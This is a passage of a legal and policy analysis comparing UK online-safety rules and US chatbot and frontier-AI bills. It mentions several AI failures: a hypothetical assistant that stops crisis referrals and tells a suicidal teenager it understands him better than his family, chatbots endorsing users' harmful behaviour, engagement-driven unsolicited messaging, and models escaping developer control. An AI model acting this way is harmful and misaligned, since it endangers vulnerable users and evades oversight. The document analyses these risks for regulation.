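On February 16 the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would make all chatbot providers protect users from illegal content. Ziady (2026) reported in *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* that the government also planned to seek powers to act faster on children's wellbeing, with possible measures including limits on children's access to chatbots. The amendment would cover sexual images of children because they are illegal. Much of the advice that could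 worsen a teenager's eating disorder is lawful, so only duties on content harmful to children, or new rules under the wider powers, would address it.

In March the government proposed changes to that bill and to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would let ministers rewrite parts of the Online Safety Act by regulation. Parliament could only accept or reject the regulations. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, quotes Woods, who says the change amounts to adding "a third of the Online Safety Act". Woods and Perrin had called a statutory duty of care "largely future-proof". The Act instead uses separate duties and defined types of service, and it needed amending within three years.

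Ministers have since also turned to more specific rules. In Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promises legislation to make major technology platforms build child protections into devices, and a requirement that apps used by children stop them from accessing or sharing nudity. The government had spent the summer negotiating with Apple and Google, but Nandy said their commitments did not match the scale of the problem. Unlike a duty of care, these rules would leave the companies little room to decide which risks to tackle.

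### Filling in the duty by code or in court

A court can apply a duty of reasonable care to a new product without waiting for anyone to amend a definition, so negligence law applied to stand-alone chatbots on the day they launched. Ofcom's codes took longer, and the children's duties took effect 21 months after the Online Safety Act became law. But with codes, every firm knows in advance what will be enough to comply, while a court judges one firm's past conduct and other firms have to guess how far the ruling applies to them.

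The two approaches also treat a firm's private knowledge differently. Suppose the firm behind the video app follows every measure in the children's code, then learns from its own data that a new livestreaming feature is drawing teenagers into competitive fasting. If the code recommends nothing for livestreams, the firm can argue that the safe harbour protects it. It must still update its risk assessment, and Ofcom can revise the code, but the Act may let the firm do nothing else for a year or more. In a negligence case, the same data would be some of the strongest evidence against it. A safe harbour is therefore most dangerous where firms know much more than the regulator, as frontier developers usually do about their own models.

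A regulator also needs to know which precautions work. Ofcom could recommend age checks and filtered feeds because platforms had been using versions of both for years. Developers have much less experience of preventing a model from helping with a biological weapon, and there is no case in which a safeguard demonstrably averted a catastrophe. An early code for frontier developers could still require testing, security and incident reporting. But if following the code guaranteed immunity, developers would have less reason to look for better safeguards. The 1974 Act's arrangement seems safer, because a firm that follows the code can still be found in breach of its duty, while ignoring the code counts as evidence against it.

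## Companion-chatbot bills and duties over what a model says

Social media laws deal mainly with what users post and how platforms keep them watching. A chatbot composes its own replies, so a legislature that wants to protect children from those replies has to decide how far the firm is responsible for them. American lawmakers have tried four approaches. Some bills require set procedures, such as referring a suicidal user to a crisis line. Some keep minors away from certain chatbots, and others give parents controls. A few set a general standard and let the firm choose its precautions.

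Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and several federal ones by August 2026. These are the most important for comparing kinds of duty:

| Law or proposal | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | What counts as breach | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion-chatbot platforms | Any user, with extra duties to known minors | No suicide protocol, or missing disclosures | In force |
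| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | Any user | No suicide protocol, or missing reminders that the companion isn't human | In force |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Firms that offer chatbots | Any user, with a ban for minors | No age check, or a minor allowed to use an AI companion | Not enacted |
| CHATBOT Act (federal) | Chatbot providers | A minor's use of the service | No family accounts, or no verifiable parental consent | Not enacted; through Senate committee |
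| AB 1064 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | Offering the chatbot to a child | The chatbot is foreseeably capable of any of six behaviours | Vetoed in 2025 |
| Adam's Law, SB 1119 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | A new or substantially modified chatbot, or use by children | No risk assessment, missing safeguards, or no reasonable measures against listed outputs | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 |
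| Chatbot duty of care (federal proposals) | Developers and deployers | Foreseeable harm to minors | Failure to take reasonable precautions | Not enacted |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (November 30, 2026) says that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them.

### Protocols and disclosures

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) allows a companion chatbot to engage with users only if its operator "maintains a protocol for preventing the production" of content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. This duty covers users of every age, so an operator can't avoid it by not knowing which users are children.

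When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, has a similar structure. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal talk, and to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human. The state attorney general enforces it.

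Rules like these are easy to follow and fairly easy to check, but they are less clear about a protocol that doesn't work. "Maintains a protocol" could mean that a written procedure is enough, while "for preventing" suggests that the procedure has to be capable of preventing something. A court would probably reject a protocol that the operator never switched on, but it is harder to predict how it would treat one that catches nine suicidal messages in ten.

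SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. A chatbot can meet this definition even if its operator doesn't market it as a companion. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but people use general-purpose assistants for far more than that. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argues that even a bot used mainly for an exempt purpose could be covered if it can also meet social needs.

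### Access bans and age checks

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would require chatbot providers to verify every user's age and keep minors from using AI companions, which it defines as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it poses a risk of encouraging minors to engage in sexual conduct. A similar offence would cover chatbots that encourage suicide or violence.

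A firm violates an access ban if it lets a minor in, regardless of how careful it was. The difficulty is instead in defining a companion, since a firm can describe the same model as a friend or as a study aid.

### Parental controls

The CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require providers to offer family accounts and obtain verifiable parental consent before a minor uses the service. LaCasse's *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* reports that the bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote on August 5, 2026. Ambrose adds that parents could set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and push notifications. A provider would breach such a law by failing to supply the controls, regardless of what the chatbot told the child.

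At the same meeting, the committee argued over how long a chatbot's memory of a child should last. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would have capped it at 30 days. Markey thinks long, personalised exchanges deepen a child's attachment and weaken safeguards. Cruz replied that long-term memory can be useful and that parents should decide. The committee adopted his amendment removing the cap by 15 votes to 13, along party lines.

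### AB 1064 and the "foreseeably capable" test

California's AB 1064 would have gone much further than SB 243. The enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor and reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), would have let an operator offer children a companion chatbot only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six behaviours:

1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
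2. offering unsupervised mental health therapy, or discouraging the child from seeking help
3. encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
4. engaging in sexually explicit interactions
5. prioritising validation of the user's beliefs or desires over accuracy or the child's safety
6. optimising engagement in a way that overrides the other five safeguards

The bill prescribes no particular safeguards, but it does not impose a duty of reasonable care. Compliance depends on whether the chatbot could still do what the bill forbids, however careful the operator had been.

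A standard based on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of could penalise the operator that tests most thoroughly. Language models produce varied replies, so a model is capable of a failure even if it rarely occurs. Suppose an operator runs several million test conversations and finds that, with its safeguards in place, its chatbot encourages self-harm in only one in a million. The chatbot is then capable of encouraging self-harm, and the operator has foreseen it. A rival that ran 200 tests and found nothing would have a better argument that the behaviour was unforeseeable, although a court might ask what proper testing would have revealed.

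The fifth behaviour is the hardest to avoid. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a Stanford study which found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. Probably no chatbot on the market could have met this part of the test.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, quoted in F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025), he warned that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products" by minors. His warning seems right given the enrolled text, because the attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation without showing that any child was hurt, and a cautious operator would have shut minors out.

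The bill defined a companion chatbot more narrowly than SB 243 did. To qualify, a chatbot had to remember past interactions, sustain a dialogue about personal matters and ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. An assistant that did only the first two would have been exempt.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, the most important state chatbot statute of 2026, on September 10. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but the company publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The bill built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had proposed and then halted.

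The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot. An operator that allows child users must take "reasonable measures to prevent" 14 kinds of output, including encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and flattery out of proportion to the context. Several of these come from AB 1064, but SB 1119 applies a different legal test. A single bad reply doesn't put the operator in breach if its precautions were reasonable, and an operator that tests heavily can use the results to show that it took care.

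The change seems to have come late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the June draft as requiring "measures that prevent" such outputs, without mentioning reasonableness.

Adam's Law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. Push notifications are off. Memory of past conversations is also off, with some exceptions for older teenagers. Operators must either determine users' ages, mainly from data supplied by the device or app store, or give everyone the main child protections.

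The statute also contains something close to a duty of care. Before launching a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and take "measures that reasonably mitigate any child safety risk identified in the risk assessment". A child safety risk is a reasonably foreseeable risk of a covered harm, such as physical harm or severe psychological harm. This duty resembles the British approach of assessing a risk and then acting on it, and it could cover dangers that are not among the 14 outputs.

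Two features weaken the duty to assess and mitigate risks. The operator has to mitigate only the risks its own assessment identified, so a prosecutor who wanted to penalise an oversight would have to argue that the assessment wasn't comprehensive. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, a child who suffers actual harm can sue over the more specific duties, such as the crisis protocol, the default settings and the measures against listed outputs, but only public prosecutors can enforce this one. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

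Adam's Law may also leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its new duties do not start until July 1. As written, California will have no rule requiring break reminders during that period, though the suicide protocol for all users will remain.

Newsom signed more than ten online safety bills that day. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes a four-year ban on making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16 (SB 867) and penalties of up to $1 million per child for social media companies that negligently harm children (AB 2). California attached large penalties to an open negligence standard for social media, an industry with years of litigation behind it, but specified most of the precautions for chatbots.

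### A 15-year-old's conversations

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose assistant for homework, on an account that gives his true age. Over four weeks he tells it several times that he doesn't want to go on living. At first the assistant refers him to a crisis line each time. Later, late in long conversations, it stops doing so and tells him it understands him better than his family does. In the last week he says he intends to kill himself that weekend. The decline in the assistant's replies is realistic, since the legislative findings in AB 1064 state that safety measures become less effective in long conversations.

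The assistant is probably a companion chatbot under SB 243, because it can sustain a relationship. The early referrals comply with the law, and the missing ones are probably violations, unless a court decides that having a protocol was enough. The operator doesn't have to connect one week's remarks with the next or alert anyone. New York's law would lead to much the same result.

If the assistant counted as an AI companion under the GUARD Act, the provider would have to keep the user out. But the provider would argue that it designed the assistant for work and study. If that argument succeeded, the user could continue after an age check, and the provider's main concern would be the criminal offence, which requires knowledge or recklessness.

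The CHATBOT Act would make his parents more likely to know he was using the assistant. They could limit his time on it or turn off notifications. Those controls might help, but they don't govern what the assistant says to him when he does use it. The controls would help least if his parents were contributing to his distress.

Under AB 1064, an assistant that sometimes asked a child, unprompted, how he was feeling would be a companion chatbot, and the operator would almost certainly have broken the law by letting him use it at all. If the assistant never asked, the bill would not apply, even if its later replies were identical.

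From July 2027, Adam's Law would cover this case most fully. The missing referrals would count against the operator. So would the remark about his family, because the law's 14 listed outputs include claims to a special understanding of the child, though the operator could still show that its preventive measures were reasonable. Once the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide, it must choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to his and giving him a streamlined connection to a crisis helpline. Because this duty depends on the operator's own determination, an operator with poor detection might never trigger it.

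His case also shows why memory is difficult to regulate. An assistant that remembers earlier weeks can become more of a confidant, which worries Markey, but it can also recognise that a remark is the fifth of its kind in a month. Adam's Law turns memory off by default but exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so an operator could keep a record of warning signs without keeping the rest of the child's conversations.

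Under an open duty of care, a court would consider what a reasonable firm would have done about the whole four weeks. Even if no statute mentioned long conversations, the operator would probably lose if its tests had shown that referrals become less frequent in them and a second model that checked each conversation for warning signs would have cost little. But when designing the product, an operator could not be sure whether that second model would be enough, or whether it would also need human reviewers or a way to contact the user's parents.

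### An open duty or targeted safeguards

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would demonstrate reasonable care by running safety evaluations and publishing the results. The group argues mainly that companies can withdraw voluntary safeguards that conflict with growth. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention". A duty of care would cover such a tactic without a separate rule on unsolicited messages.

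The group's most recent example is Common Sense Media's October 2026 rating of ChatGPT for Teens as an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group thinks that risk assessments and a duty of care would probably have made OpenAI catch and fix this before release. But California had required crisis referrals since January, so the finding supports enforcing specific rules at least as much as it supports adding a broad one.

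*Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) argues that lawsuits come too late, and that Congress has stepped in before when consumer risks became foreseeable and widespread. Nonnecke cites with approval Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create a duty of care for chatbots. She points to the federal laws on vehicle and product safety, and notes that the car and toy industries still prosper. These examples counter the claim that safety rules kill innovation, but they are weaker support for an open-ended duty of care, because American car safety law works largely through detailed standards for things like brakes and seat belts.

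Nonnecke also expects a reasonableness standard to be easier on startups, since courts would be unlikely to demand as much of them as of the largest companies. Detailed rules can be hard on small firms, and a startup group objected to SB 1119's costs for that reason. But Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. If small firms make those chatbots, the more lenient standard would apply to products that some of the most vulnerable users choose.

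Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agrees that child suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation. The report's recommendations include parental controls, rules on conversations about suicide, and an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device. Ambrose rejects universal age checks, time limits, content restrictions and "nebulous definitions of 'harm'", arguing that broad rules copied from social media cut children off from useful tools and still miss the actual dangers. Adam's Law contains several measures that Ambrose lists as mistakes, such as time limits and rules against flattery, but its use of age data from devices resembles the child flag.

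The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is suspicious of both approaches. It opposes KOSA partly because it expects a duty of care to push companies into checking everyone's age, which means collecting identity documents or face scans from adults too. It also objects to the more targeted CHATBOT Act, which *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) calls a "one-size-fits-all mandate". A more specific rule reduces uncertainty for firms but doesn't help families for whom the rule is wrong.

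The case for targeted rules is strongest where people already know what a good response looks like. A chatbot should refer a suicidal teenager to crisis services every time, and companies should ensure this without waiting to be sued. The case is weaker for emotional dependence that builds up over weeks, because the operator has the conversation records and legislators are largely guessing. For that problem, a duty to look for risks and reduce them would do more than another targeted rule, provided that someone outside the company can check how thoroughly it looked.

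## Frontier AI bills, from reasonable assurance to reasonable care to disclosure

Adam's Law will require chatbot operators to reduce the risks to children that their own assessments identify. Two years before signing it, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have put a comparable duty on developers of the largest AI models, for dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids. California and New York have since enacted frontier AI laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, but neither law requires developers to take reasonable care.

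### Critical harm and the release ban

SB 1047's final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It defined critical harm as any of four things that such a model causes or "materially" enables:

1. mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
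2. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
3. casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
4. other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

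The bill didn't define how many casualties count as "mass". Its fourth item also made its list open-ended, unlike KOSA's closed list of seven harms.

The bill did not count information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A model that repeated a textbook passage to a terrorist would therefore not have enabled harm in the bill's sense. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that this exception has limits. It would not apply if a model did the work of an expert by combining obscure virology papers into a method for making a weapon, even though every paper was public.

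Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. The developer chose the contents, but the protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run, including tests for what other people might do with the model after modifying it, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to implement the protocol as written, make senior staff responsible for it, publish a redacted copy and hire an independent auditor every year.

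Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. A separate provision banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm. The ban also covered the developer's internal use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

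AB 1064, the vetoed companion-chatbot bill, treated a foreseeable capability for harm as a breach in itself. Under SB 1047, a developer that found its model capable of critical harm needed safeguards, and release was unlawful if the remaining risk was unreasonable. A developer that tested thoroughly was therefore not in breach merely because it found such a capability.

### Reasonable assurance

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 set a different standard. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows one draft with the committee's proposed changes marked. Under the older wording, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. That assurance had to include a safety margin and account for later modifications.

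The committee removed this exemption, and by July 3 the phrase "reasonable assurance" had moved into the rules on the protocol. The California Legislature's July draft required a protocol that, if followed, would provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to name, before training, the specific tests and results that would be enough to provide that assurance.

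The draft stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but didn't define what it did mean. Opponents tended to leave out this disclaimer when they said the bill demanded proof of safety. The closest guide is probably auditing, where the phrase means a high but not absolute level of confidence in a company's accounts.

Reasonable assurance, a degree of confidence, is easy to confuse with unreasonable risk, a level of danger. Suppose a reasonable person would accept a one-in-a-million chance that a model enables a mass-casualty attack, but not a one-in-a-thousand chance. To have reasonable assurance, the developer needs evidence that justifies confidence that its model's risk is acceptable. If the best available tests can't distinguish between the two levels of risk, the developer doesn't have that evidence, however carefully it ran the tests.

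A reasonable care standard would be easier for the same developer to meet. A court would ask whether it had run the tests and built the safeguards that a reasonable developer would. Crude tests might be enough if nobody had better ones.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill in August 2024, replacing reasonable assurance with reasonable care throughout. According to Calvin, the reason was that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The amended protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers no longer had to specify before training which test results would count as passing. Instead, they had to describe a testing procedure and then, before release, record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat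 the tests. This was a sensible correction, since a developer can't know exactly which tests it will need before training a model.

A smaller change of wording may have mattered as much. The July draft banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the final text changed "can" to "will". A model whose safeguards anyone can bypass in an afternoon can help with a weapon, but whether it will depends on who is likely to try and how far they would get. The change brought the ban closer to ordinary negligence, where the probability of harm matters, and gave developers more room to argue that an attack was unlikely.

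The final text also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models"
- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

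The July draft included similar factors, but only for model jury instructions that a new state agency would propose and the courts could decline to adopt. The final text put the factors in the statute itself, as "relevant but not conclusive".

The comparison with other developers, one of the four factors, gives a court something to measure against where no settled practice exists, and gives each firm a reason to keep up with the most careful one. But few firms train models this large, and they compete with one another. If all of them released models after a week of biological testing because none wanted to be last to market, a firm that also tested for a week would be "comparable". A court could still find a week inadequate because the factors weren't conclusive, but it would need expert evidence from outside the industry.

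### Weaker standard or existing law?

The sponsors presented the change as a clarification of what developers already owed. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, argues that tort law already makes developers liable if they fail to take reasonable care and somebody suffers foreseeable harm. California's Civil Code does contain a general duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes as existing law.

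Anthropic (2024), the developer of Claude, took a similar view in a letter to Newsom on August 21. It had asked for amendments and got many of them, and now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. According to the letter, the bill clarified tort law so that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks", and tied their liability to the quality of their protocols.

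Downstream risks show why a restatement could still be useful. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon and kills people with it, the developer will argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the deaths, and courts sometimes agree. That argument is much harder to win under a statute that defines critical harm to include harm a model materially enables and requires developers to take care to prevent it.

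Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees that reasonable care already applied to developers, but concludes that switching from reasonable assurance to reasonable care probably made the bill less rigorous. Reasonable assurance likely demanded more confidence in a model's safety, while reasonable care had hundreds of years of precedent, so developers would have a better idea of what was required of them. Brookings considered another August amendment more significant. That amendment, which Anthropic had requested, limited the state's power to penalise unsafe practices before harm was imminent.

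Both descriptions of the change seem right, because they compare the final bill with different things. The final text was weaker than the July draft because a developer that had taken every sensible step and still didn't know whether its model was dangerous could meet the general standard, subject to the release ban. It still added a good deal to existing tort law. Negligence law doesn't require anyone to write a protocol, publish it, follow it as written or submit to a yearly audit. It also doesn't forbid a product launch, since it ordinarily gives people a claim only after they are hurt.

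The release ban could also have been stricter than negligence. Read literally, it depended on the risk the model posed, regardless of what the developer knew, so a firm that tested carefully and missed a danger might still have broken it. The section-by-section summary explains an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which doesn't settle whether the developer's knowledge matters. A court would probably have judged the risk on what the developer knew or should have discovered, since it would be strange to punish a firm for a danger nobody could have found.

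The amendments did not satisfy the bill's main critics. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly on August 19 that the new text was clearer and more flexible, but that "substantial problems" remained with the bill's underlying construct. Anthropic's reservation about the new standard was that auditors would have to measure compliance with the whole bill, including its language on reasonable care, and might lose sight of the core safety questions if they did this badly. An auditor can easily check whether a firm ran a test on the date it promised, but deciding whether a reasonable firm would have run a different test takes much more judgement.

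### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and the governor vetoed it on September 29. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives three main reasons.

He objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He said smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted any framework to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and to keep pace with the technology.

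Newsom did not criticize the reasonable care standard in his message. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

His first objection is fair, since training cost is a rough proxy for danger, but it is a reason to extend the law to small dangerous models, not to exempt large ones. The second objection fits some AI risks better than others. The danger from a model that screens job applicants depends on where an employer uses it, but a model that can help design a pathogen endangers anyone the pathogen could reach, even if the developer sells the model as a writing assistant. A duty based on deployment settings would therefore suit companion chatbots much better than models that could help make biological weapons.

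Newsom's later decision also suggests that model size was not the main obstacle to signing SB 1047. Exactly a year after vetoing it, he signed a law that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. Like SB 1047, it doesn't vary those duties by deployment setting. The two differ mainly in what they require developers to do.

### SB 53 and the duty to follow one's own plan

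After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to put those recommendations into law, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The bill addressed Newsom's third objection reasonably well, because requiring developers to disclose test results and accidents produces some of the evidence he wanted.

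SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 has four main parts:

- Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.
- Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large ones must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.
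- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death.
- Employees who report a danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, receive protection against retaliation.

A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds of model behaviour the law covers: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escape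 from the control of the developer or user. These are close to SB 1047's critical harms, but SB 53 replaces "mass casualties" with a number and doubles the damage threshold.

The important difference is in what each bill requires developers to do about the harm it defines. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. SB 53 requires them to write about, test for and report on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to reduce that risk to a reasonable level or forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable one.

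The provisions on emergency shutdown shifted in the same way. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they could, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in its analysis.

SB 53 kept one binding duty over safety practice. The legislature's digest, reproduced by CalMatters, states that a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so a developer that promises a safeguard there and doesn't provide it breaks the law. SB 1047 also required developers to implement their protocols as written, but it set a standard for what the protocols had to contain, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide how demanding its framework will be.

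Late amendments softened the law further. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new maximum is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer. The amendments also excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Developers no longer have to publish assessments of models they use only internally, but must send the state confidential summaries instead.

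Anthropic had warned of the weakness in this approach a year earlier, in its letter on SB 1047. It supported transparency but said that under transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 may discourage ambitious promises, because a firm that commits to less is less likely to violate its commitments. But journalists, customers and competitors can read the frameworks, and a conspicuously thin one would embarrass the firm. Ordinary negligence law also still applies, and victims' lawyers would read the framework after a disaster.

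The result is rather odd compared with Adam's Law, which will require chatbot operators to mitigate the risks to children that they identify. A company that identifies a risk of mass casualties from its model must instead describe how it handles such risks and then follow that description.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act moved from a duty of care to disclosure within a few months. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* reports that she approved it on the condition that amendments bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

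The original text of New York's RAISE Act resembled SB 1047. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that the text left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulations or lawsuits. Developers also had to put safeguards against such a risk in place before deployment. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson calls these obligations "fundamentally different" from transparency rules, which only require a firm to describe its risks.

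The amended Act removes the ban on deployment and the annual independent audit, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers also replaced the coverage test based on spending on computing power with California's revenue threshold of $500 million (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). Large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports, as in California.

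Some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and share enforcement with the attorney general. Financial regulators have experience examining large companies before they fail, which could help if the legislature ever gives the office a substantive standard to apply.

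Legislatures in both states thus approved bans on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither ban took effect. Requirements for independent audits never took effect either, although California's working group had recommended audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicted that safety advocates would keep pressing for them, and Illinois's SB 315 includes them. Audits address a weakness in disclosure laws, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a firm followed its framework. They don't replace a duty of care, because an auditor who checks a firm against its own framework can report whether the firm kept its promises but not whether those promises were good enough.

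| Text | Central obligation | Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Independent audit | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, July 2024 | A protocol that provides reasonable assurance | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | Amended |
| SB 1047, final | Reasonable care, with a protocol | Yes | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | No | No | In force |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Safeguards against unreasonable risk | Yes | Yearly | Amended before it took effect |
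| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a framework and follow it | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### A warning sign before launch

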